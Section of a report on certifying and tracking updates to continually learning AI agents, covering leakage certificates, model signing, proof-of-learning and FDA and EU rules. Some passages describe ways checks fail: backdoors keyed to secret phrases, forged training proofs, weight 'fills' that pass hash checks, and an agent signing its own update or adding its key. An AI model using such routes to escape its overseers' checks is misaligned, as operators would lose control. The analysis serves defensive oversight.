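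This last failure matters for Composer, because Cursor trains all of its weights. Composer also learns by reinforcement learning, for which the evidence is more encouraging but thin. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir rewarded models for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Even without anchoring, the two stronger models changed only 0.8 to 2.0 percent of their multiple-choice decisions outside mathematics, but they changed the substance of about one in ten short factual answers, roughly twice the floor. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning on long exchanges with users.

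### Why chat cannot earn a certificate

The certificate needs a decision that software can compare, such as a letter, a category or a choice between paying and refusing a claim. When the models wrote out their answers to the multiple-choice questions, five of six anchored updates still qualified for a 5 percent certificate, and the sixth just missed with an upper limit of 5.1 percent.

In open-ended conversation, by contrast, no model met the standard for even a 10 percent certificate, including the one that had not been updated. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and had a larger model judge whether the old and new replies had the same substance. Even without an update, running the same messages in different batches changed 21.4 percent of Qwen's replies and 11.4 percent of Llama's. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which then affects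 the rest of a long reply. Plain updates changed 40 to 51 percent of replies, and anchoring reduced this to 23 to 36 percent.

The exact percentages depend on a judge whose error rate nobody had measured against human judgments. Better engineering could lower the noise floor, for example by making a server's results independent of how it groups requests. Until then, an operator can certify an agent's choices from a fixed list, perhaps including which tool it calls first, but not the advice it gives in conversation, which is where GPT-4o's flattery appeared.

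### How small changes add up

A live loop needs more than a good certificate for each update, because every candidate becomes the next incumbent. Usama and Qadir prove a bound for this case. Let ℓ_t be the share of all traffic on which update t changes a decision outside its own declared region, so that ℓ_t = (1 − m_t)·λ_t. After T updates, consider the inputs that lie outside every region declared so far. The share of traffic that consists of such inputs and now gets a different decision from the one the original model made is at most

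ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

If the first and last models disagree on an input outside every declared region, at least one update along the way must have changed the decision on that input, and that change was leakage.

The theorem's bound is a simple sum, and its growth does not slow as updates accumulate. If every update may leak 5 percent, the total reaches 100 percent after 20 updates. At one checkpoint every five hours, that takes 100 hours, or just over four days. The factor (1 − m_t) does not extend this time. It makes each term slightly smaller, but the declared regions also remove at least as large a share of the traffic that the bound covers. After 20 updates, the operator could hold 20 valid certificates for a model that had changed every decision outside the declared regions.

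This is the worst case, in which each update changes decisions on different inputs and no later update reverses them. If each update instead changed a random 5 percent of decisions, about 64 percent would have changed at least once after 20 updates (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real updates overlap more than that, because they tend to change the same close decisions. Usama and Qadir applied medical, legal, news and factual updates one after another. Without anchoring, 19.0 percent of Qwen's decisions and 41.1 percent of Llama's changed outside all four regions, compared with 4.3 and 5.8 percent with anchoring.

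A stricter limit on each update would not make certification practical for an agent that updates often. To keep the total share of changed decisions below 5 percent over 1,750 updates, each update could change only about 0.003 percent. Certifying that would take more than 100,000 inputs with no changed decisions, even in a test of fixed size, and rounding noise alone would change several hundred of those decisions. It is easier to keep the chance of any false certificate at 5 percent over an unlimited sequence of updates. The operator has to test later updates more strictly, but the 20th would need only 296 unchanged inputs instead of 158.

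It is better to compare the latest model directly with the original. For the anchored sequences, adding up the separate certificates gave upper limits of 12.0 percent for Qwen and 17.6 percent for Llama. Direct comparison gave upper limits of 5.2 and 6.8 percent, much closer to the measured drift. But after many updates, the declared regions may cover most of the traffic, and a low figure for the remainder would then give little assurance. Someone would have to review the accumulated changes and approve a new reference model.

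Medical statisticians use the term bio-creep for a similar problem in drug approval. A new drug may be approved for being almost as good as the current one, and a series of such approvals can lower the standard. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software that keeps learning. Accuracy regularly declined under simple approval rules that did not control errors over the whole sequence of updates. Rules that did control them reduced the decline and still let most useful updates through.

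If a candidate is compared only with the first approved model, the software can lose everything it has gained since. An operator could therefore require each candidate to pass a comparison with both the first model and the current one. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) suggest another option, a cumulative budget of permitted losses. Once the budget is used up, the loop would have to stop until a person had reviewed it.

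### Other ways to compare two models

Leakage shows where a model changed. Three other kinds of test answer different questions, and an approver may need more than one of them.

**Model equality testing** checks whether two models differ at all. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares models' answers to the same prompts and tests whether answers from different models differ more than answers from the same model. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed measurably from those of the original weights. The test also detected that a model had been fine-tuned on code by examining how it continued Wikipedia articles, an early sign that training on one kind of task can change behavior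 on others.

Newer versions cost less. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts where two possible first words of the response are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the weights can then change which word comes first. This reduced the cost about thirtyfold. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

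These tests can't show whether an update should be approved, because every useful update changes the model. They can help customers discover unannounced updates, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports an earlier finding that tests based only on a model's outputs are unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions. An operator with access to the weight file should compare its hash instead.

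**DISCERN** tests whether an update made a model less accurate (Balachandran, 2026, *Pay Only for Disagreement*). Two models are equally right or wrong wherever they give the same answer, so if the old and new models disagree on less than 1 percent of inputs, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 1 point, and nobody has to label anything. In Balachandran's tests, 56 percent of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed more often, people had to label only a sample of the disagreements. A typical audit then took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labeling inputs at random.

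This suits routine retraining that should change almost nothing. An update like the news rule changes too many decisions to pass without labels. Even with labels, DISCERN would not flag the medical update's changes outside medicine, because accuracy there had risen. DISCERN also requires a defined correct answer, so Balachandran excludes open-ended chat.

**Slice-wise certification** applies the same test separately to each part of the traffic, such as each language or type of customer. Zhang and colleagues keep the incumbent unless the evidence shows that the candidate is worse by no more than a set tolerance on every part. In a simulation with 32 parts, they made a candidate fall just outside the tolerance on one part. A gate that blocked only proven harm released this candidate in 99.7 percent of trials, while a gate that required proof of safety released it in 2.6 percent.

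Cursor says it looks for significant regressions before each release. If that means blocking a candidate only when the harm is statistically clear, a smaller test suite would make the gate easier to pass. A gate that requires proof of safety is harder to pass when there are few test examples. When Zhang and colleagues tried their gate of this kind on small models that classify handwritten digits, it rejected every candidate, including some that were more accurate on average, because it had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit.

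Another simulation tested 100 harmful candidates without correcting for the number of attempts, and at least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials.

| Method | Question | Human labels | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage certificate | Did decisions change outside the declared region? | None | Harm inside the region |
| Model equality testing | Is this the same model? | None | Small changes, if there are few samples |
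| DISCERN | Did average accuracy fall? | Only for some disagreements | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Slice-wise certification | Did any listed part get worse? | Usually for every test input | Harm to parts that nobody listed |

### Changes that all of these tests can miss

A low average can hide a large change in a small part of the traffic. To test knowledge editing, Usama and Qadir trained one update to replace 400 facts with false ones. With anchoring, it leaked only 5.3 percent on Qwen, but it changed 89 percent of the decisions on the questions most similar to the edited ones, which made up 3.6 percent of the traffic. An approver who knows which parts matter can demand a separate certificate for each, and refusals are an obvious choice. In a separate check on 720 unsafe prompts, the medical updates changed at most 2.1 percent of refusals, against a floor of up to 1 percent.

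Rare changes are harder to catch. Suppose an update makes an agent do something dangerous on one input in 10,000. An audit of 158 inputs has a 1.6 percent chance of including such a case. At the scale of Cursor's Tab, the change would affect about 40,000 requests a day. A larger audit would help only up to a point, because ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs with no changed decision, but rounding noise alone would change the decision on more than 200 of them. If the behavior depends on a secret phrase that never appears in ordinary traffic, a random sample of that traffic will miss it, however large the sample is.

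A model may give a harmful answer only rarely, even when asked the same question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found questions for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. A test that compares only the model's most likely answers before and after an update would miss a tenfold increase in how often such an answer appears.

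Specialized methods can estimate these small probabilities with far fewer attempts. The tail-risk method estimates the probability of harmful answers to a given question, using a judge to recognize them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead searches the model's internal activity for the conditions that produce a specified rare event. An operator could run both methods before and after an update on a short list of dangerous behaviors, but the comparison would cover only behaviors someone had thought to list.

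## What signatures, records and proofs of training can show

A leakage certificate compares one candidate with one incumbent, so it is of little use if someone later deploys a different file. Signing is an easy way to prevent this, and some large companies already sign the models they publish. With a few more signatures, a record can also show who approved an update and which checkpoint to restore. It is much harder to prove that the training happened as the record describes.

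### Signing and checking a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers all of a model's files together. The process has five steps:

1. The signing program hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It can hash pieces of a very large file in parallel.
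2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. The signer can enter the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest.

CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that users verify a model's signature both after download and just before loading it. The second check matters for an agent that can write to its own weights, because the file may have changed since the first.

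A private key that sits on a server for years may leak. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, an announcement from the open-source project Sigstore, explains how signers can avoid long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into an append-only log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, anyone can find the entry in the log, but the company has to look for it. The documentation for the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

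NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalog includes Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but doesn't show that Meta trained it. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

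Under the instructions in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users download the certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful user would keep an earlier copy of the certificate or obtain one by another route.

Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has also integrated the format, according to OpenSSF. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* page describes the feature as experimental.

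### Build records and a proposed chain

To document how a model was made, developers can use the same kind of build records as software companies. SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, defines a record of how a system built a file and from which inputs. in-toto, a related project, defines a common format in which every statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a particular type of claim about it.

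In a GitHub discussion, the developer ralphbean noted that a model signature, an SLSA record and a list of components can all take this form, and asked whether the signature should include the hashes of the other statements. It probably should, because otherwise a distributor could pass on a signed model without an unfavorable test report, and the recipient would have no way to know that the report existed.

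Models also tend to have longer histories than ordinary programs. In *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), OpenSSF's working group considered how to keep a model from accumulating more record files than model files. The group is studying summaries that would help a verifier decide how far back to look. A loop like Composer's, which could add up to 1,750 parents a year, would need something like these summaries.

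*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. The data, the weights, any compressed version and each deployment have separate signed statements, each containing the hash of the statement before it. The server signs every answer together with the hash of the weights in use. For an agent that changes every few hours, users would have signed evidence of which checkpoint gave them a particular answer.

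The data statement uses a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The trainer can later prove that a document was in the collection by supplying one extra hash for each level of the tree. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, the proof needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The proof does not reveal the other documents, and this method can't show that a document was absent.

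Sharif's sample records lack fields that an agent that keeps learning would need: the checkpoint that training started from, the person who approved the release and the version to restore. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets many internet standards. Sharif intends it for the standards track, but the IETF has not endorsed it. Such drafts last at most six months unless renewed, and this one, dated March 31, 2026, was due to expire on October 2.

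### The record for one adapter

Suppose the insurer wants its claims agent to apply new rules on car repairs. Adapter 17 is in service, and an engineer proposes adapter 18. A complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Role that signs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Apply the new repair rules; hash of the declared region | Proposer |
| Data | One hash covering 4,120 past claims; the rule that selected them | Data supplier |
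| Parent | Hashes of the base model and adapter 17 | Trainer |
| Training code | Hashes of the program and its settings; the random seed | Trainer |
| Result | Hash of adapter 18 | Trainer |
| Test results | Scores of both adapters; leakage of at most 4.1 percent; hash of the tests | Evaluator |
| Approval | Adapter 18 may handle claims from December 7, 2026 | Approver |
| Expiry | March 7, 2027 | Approver |
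| Rollback target | Hash of adapter 17 | Approver |
| Release | Hashes of the base model, adapter 18 and all the statements above | Signer |
| Deployment | Servers and starting time | Deployer |

Each role has its own key. The head of claims, who is the approver, keeps hers on a small device she carries, so neither the engineer nor the agent can use it. Her approval includes the hashes of adapter 18 and of the test report. If someone later replaces the report with a more favorable one, its hash will not match the one in her approval.

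The server's loading software can enforce much of this. It loads an adapter only if the files match their hashes, every required role has signed, the proposer's key differs from the evaluator's and the approver's, the approval is still valid, and the rollback target is in storage. It would reject the insurer's earlier Monday update because nobody approved it, and the Friday update because the engineer tested his own work and kept no list of the data.

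The expiry date requires someone to review the adapter after three months, but the insurer also has to decide what happens if nobody does. Automatically returning to adapter 17 is a poor rule if that adapter's approval has expired too. It would be safer to warn the head of claims well in advance and have human staff take over the claims if she does not renew the approval.

Existing tools can produce such a record, but not automatically. In version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's tool, the signed statement lists files and their hashes, and support for including information about the model is planned. The insurer would have to write the other fields as separate in-toto statements and program the server to check them.

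### What a verifier can conclude

Six months later, an investigator can confirm that adapter 18 has not changed since the trainer signed it and that somebody with the head of claims' key approved that exact file. She can find its parent and the version to restore. If the insurer also logged the statements, she can check that the approval came before the deployment.

She cannot conclude that adapter 18 behaves safely. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. An evaluator can attach a signed test score, but might have run the wrong tests or made up the score.

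The hash fixes which 4,120 claims the data supplier declared, but those claims could contain false information, and the engineer could have trained on 100 others that he never listed. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to undo many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so even a few unlisted examples could matter.

CoSAI's approach makes signers answerable for false statements. Users decide whose claims they trust, and if a claim turns out to be false, they trust that signer less. This gives companies and employees a reason to be careful, but it works only after someone discovers the falsehood.

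What a signature shows also depends on who the signer is. Sigstore can issue a certificate to an automated workflow as well as to a person. An agent that is allowed to start such a workflow can obtain a valid signature on its own update, so the server should still require a person's approval.

### Threshold keys and forced rollbacks

Old signatures also remain valid. If adapter 12 had a known weakness, an attacker could put it back on the server with its original signature, and it would pass the signature check. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, addresses this problem. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

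TUF does not sign the software files directly. It signs lists, each with a version number and an expiry date:

- The root list names the keys that servers should trust for the other lists.
- The targets list gives the hashes of the approved files.
- The snapshot list records which versions of the targets lists belong together. This stops an attacker from combining, for example, a new base model with an adapter made for the old one.
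- The timestamp list identifies the latest snapshot. Software signs it again at regular intervals.

A server remembers the latest version numbers it has accepted and rejects lower ones. If an attacker blocks new lists, the server detects the problem when the old ones expire. Because the lists expire, they must be re-signed regularly. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes this re-signing as the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. For an agent that keeps learning, though, the blocked update might be the one that replaces a faulty checkpoint.

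An operator can still deliberately return to an old model, because the version numbers apply to the lists, not the weights. Suppose targets list 41 names adapter 18, which starts rejecting valid claims. The insurer issues list 42, which names adapter 17 again, and signs it like any other release. Servers accept it because 42 is higher than 41. They would reject list 40 if an attacker replayed it, even though it also names adapter 17 and has a valid signature. Restoring the adapter therefore requires a new approval and leaves a record of who ordered the change.

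TUF also lets each role require signatures from several keys. The insurer could give three people one key each and require any two. A thief with one key could not release an update, and the insurer could still release one if a key were lost. If each key had an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least two being stolen would be about 0.03 percent. Keys stored on the same server would not give this protection, since an attacker would probably get them all at once.

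These rules are hard to follow when a model is retrained often. TUF forbids online keys, which sign automatically, for any role that servers ultimately trust to choose the files they install. In a five-hour retraining loop, two people would have to fetch their offline keys almost five times a day. An operator could let software sign routine updates, but anyone who took over that software could then release any checkpoint.

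Emergency rollbacks are easier to arrange. The operator could give on-call staff a separate key and program the servers to accept it only for checkpoints that already had full approval. That would be an addition to TUF. None of this protects a server if the agent can overwrite the list of trusted keys there, because the agent could add its own key.

### Replaying the training

Signed records rely on the signers' honesty. Researchers have also looked for evidence of training that would hold up if the trainer lied. Jia and colleagues proposed such a method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves intermediate checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the steps. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition in a compact form. If θᵢ is one saved checkpoint, xᵢ the data for the next step and g the training procedure,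 then the step passes when

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is a tolerance.

The method is meant to make checking a run take less work than training it, and faking a run take more. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the trainer has falsified 1 percent of them. A verifier who repeats 100 random steps does 1 percent of the work and has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one false step (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If only one step is false, the chance is 1 percent. The method also needs more storage, because the trainer has to keep many intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer state for each.

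The tolerance is necessary because honest training does not always give the same result twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences grow over thousands of training steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical models, but runs on different types gave fundamentally different ones.

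The same study removed these differences by having the trainer store rounding decisions for the auditor to use. Complete training runs of an image model and of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then matched exactly across three types of GPU, so an auditor who uses this method doesn't need to allow for mismatches. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

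If a check still allows some tolerance, several checkpoints may pass it, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. These checkpoints may also behave differently, since even a tiny edit raised accuracy in the self-rewriting experiments.

Proof-of-learning has also failed against deliberate forgery. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describe attacks on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concludes from such work that false proofs can take little work to make, and lists a robust version as an unsolved problem. An operator can still use saved training steps to find mistakes, such as a wrong data file, but should not rely on them to catch a trainer who is trying to deceive.

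*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check which data a model was trained on. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so a verifier can test whether each saved checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the trainer claims to have used just before it. The trainer also commits to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to fabricate a training history. In the paper's experiments, the checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the evidence is statistical, so a handful of undeclared examples could go undetected.

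Even a perfect replay of a live loop could show that Cursor's logs and rewards produced a certain Composer checkpoint, but not that the logs were complete or that the rewards were sensible.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs that hash with a protected key. If the program also reports the hashes of its training data and of the finished weights, the chip's signature can link the program, data and weights without anyone having to repeat the training. The same method can attest to which weights a server has loaded, and Sharif's deployment record has a field for this.

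The verifier has to trust the chip's design and its maker. Researchers have broken the protections on such chips several times, in some cases by tampering with the machine itself. Tampering is a particular concern for self-hosted agents, because the operator making the claim also has physical access to the hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets a verifier check that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. The check relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every step of training from proofs that certify only some property of it.

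Proving every training step is still slow. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for an adapter with r = 8, and 31.2 seconds with r = 16. At the higher figure, a run of 10,000 steps would take about three and a half days to prove, and a five-hour cycle would leave time for fewer than 600 steps. A combined proof for 10,000 steps takes only about 0.13 seconds to check. Training only an adapter made the problem roughly ten times smaller, so proving a full-weight update such as Composer's would be much slower.

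*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by certifying the outcome of training. An auditor chooses some inputs, and the proof shows how well a particular checkpoint performs on them. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to verify, however long the training had lasted. An earlier system needed 882 seconds for a single training step of a much smaller image model.

An outcome proof could be useful with closed services, because a customer could confirm a hidden model's score without seeing its weights. But it doesn't show which data the model was trained on. A proof of every training step does tie the weights to particular data, but that data can still be harmful. For example, someone could fine-tune a model on number lists generated by a misaligned teacher model and produce a valid proof that the training followed the declared procedure.

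### Inferring ancestry without a record

Many models have no training record, or their developers keep it private, but researchers can still look for signs that two models share an origin. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. Fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's answers unchanged, so a derived model should agree with its parent unusually often. Unrelated models also give many of the same answers, so no fixed level of agreement proves that one model derives from another. The tester therefore asks several unrelated models the same questions and checks whether the suspected parent agrees with the tested model significantly more often than any of them does. In principle, users could have tried such a test on Composer before Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as its base.

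Access to the weights can provide stronger evidence. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares patterns inside two models after removing a pattern that training tends to produce in any model of that design. On the paper's benchmarks, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and adapter-merged descendants from models with independent weights. It also correctly identified which three of ten public checkpoints were related to Llama 2.

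The method works only for models with compatible structures. Its score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two checkpoints came first. It also classes a model trained to imitate another's answers as unrelated, even though that model may have picked up the other's faults. All the checkpoints of an agent that keeps learning are related, so an ancestry test could expose a model from outside that lineage but could hardly reconstruct a missing step in the agent's update history. No such test can show that anyone authorized the training.

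### A model that learns while its file stays the same

A file hash can identify the weights in service only if the server uses exactly what the file contains. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can learn while its released file stays the same, with the changed weights still passing a check against that file.

The method works on models compressed to 4 bits per weight. The compressed file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale for each block of weights. Suppose the available values in one block include 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Every number between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20 and gets the same code. Liu and colleagues call that interval a cell. If the server uses 0.23 instead of 0.20, the model behaves slightly differently, but the stored code is the same.

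Their training method moves billions of weights in this way. If Ŵ contains the stored values and M the distance from each value to the nearer edge of its cell, less a small margin, the server uses

W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s·BAᵀ)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, B and A are thin matrices like those in an adapter, and s is a fixed number. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no weight can leave its cell. Liu and colleagues call the added term a fill and store it in a separate file.

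Published 4-bit models learned 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts from the fills. On a benchmark about obscure subjects, the changed models answered 78 to 88 percent of the questions that the originals could not. The largest test covered 24 billion weights. When the researchers rounded the changed weights again with the original scales, every weight had the same code as in the released model.

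An ordinary adapter that stays separate from its base model also leaves the base file unchanged, but a fill can pass a stricter check. An inspector could copy the combined weights from the server's memory, round them with the released scales and hash the resulting codes. The hash would match the release even though the facts stored in the model had changed.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check shows only that the weights stayed inside their cells, not what they learned, so a fill could contain misleading facts. A hash of the codes alone would also miss a change to the scales, which alters the weights without altering any code. The researchers do not claim that safety tests of the released model apply to the changed one, and they recommend running behavioral tests on the changed model instead of hashing the file again. After six updates, a model with 8 billion weights scored 13.7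 points lower on one test of everyday reasoning.

The method gives an honest operator a fixed reference for every update and a simple rollback, because removing the fill restores the released model exactly. But the space in the cells runs out. In one set of experiments, each update left 78 to 85 percent of the space that the previous one had left, and the researchers estimated that a file could absorb about two to three times as much as in its first update. Rounding the weights into a new release makes more space, but it changes the file and its hash. The results cover only facts, not skills, and most come from single runs.

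An operator who compares the model in service with the last approved one should hash not only the main weight file but also the codes, the scales, every fill or adapter, and the program that combines them. Otherwise, an agent with write access could change its own behavior by adding a fill while the approved file still passed every check.

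## What the law says about systems that change after approval

The record for adapter 18 shows that the head of claims approved it. For most software, her approval would be legally enough, but a company that sells medical devices or certain other high-risk products needs an outside authorization or a formal assessment first, and a later change may require another. US device law and the EU AI Act both let a maker settle some of these changes in advance. US state laws on the most powerful AI models don't require approval, but a developer may have to publish information about a changed model.

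### Advance approval from the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices in the United States, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. A maker normally needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes a plan together with the device, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again.

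The agency explains what to submit in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patients. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will put them into service, and whether all devices will receive the same version.
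- **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The tests should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found in simulations of diagnostic software. If a version fails, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out, unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan and test again.

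A maker generally needs a new submission for a significant change that is not in the plan. It also needs one in most cases for a planned change if it did not follow the protocol, and usually for any revision of the plan. A plan cannot give the device a new intended use. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an illegal device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that makers set limits on what such updates may change. But makers generally lock their devices after authorization, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). Of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorized in 2024, 28 (16.7 percent) had a plan for updates of any kind, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.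 The FDA completed its guidance only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since.

### One update to a lung scanner's software

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which IMVARIA developed under that plan. This version adds a network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software uses version 1.

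The protocol specified in advance that version 2 could be at most 10 percentage points worse than version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0 percent | 44.6 percent |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 86.6 percent | 88.0 percent |

The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1, so the study rules out a 10-point loss but does not show that detection improved.

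The limit was generous, since a version that detected only about 32 percent of cases would have fallen within it. The study also comes partly from IMVARIA. Still, it shows that a company can define a change, set the test in advance and later compare the result with the authorized version. The change was, however, one deliberate redesign, and the new version was trained on the same group of patients as version 1, so the study provides little evidence about software that learns from every new patient.

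### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Before a company places such a system on the market under its own name, it becomes the system's "provider" and must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. An outside body carries out some of these assessments, and providers carry out the rest themselves.

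The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) allows for systems that keep learning, describing an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Under point 23 of the same article, a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

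Article 43(4) (European Union, 2024) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* (European Union, 2024) adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes.

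Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, recruiting software might learn from the candidates whom recruiters invite to interviews. Recruiters mostly see the people the software ranked highly, so their choices tend to confirm its ranking.

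None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers of constantly retrained systems will therefore have a reason to argue that no single update is significant.

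Many agents that keep learning will also fall outside the high-risk list. The list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, for example, but not the handling of car insurance claims or general coding assistants such as Composer.

### Where the exemption is unclear

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the definition of substantial modification to imaginary cases. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input. In one case, a retailer buys software that ranks outside applicants. If the retailer also uses it to decide promotions and adds video analysis, this is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it counts if the retailer only retrains the software on the past year's applications, which may shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. It is also unclear if the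 vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act depends largely on what the provider wrote in the initial assessment. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly, much as a developer could declare a very large region in a leakage test. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. In their reading, retraining is a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation, so even an improvement could require a new assessment if the provider had not planned for it. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

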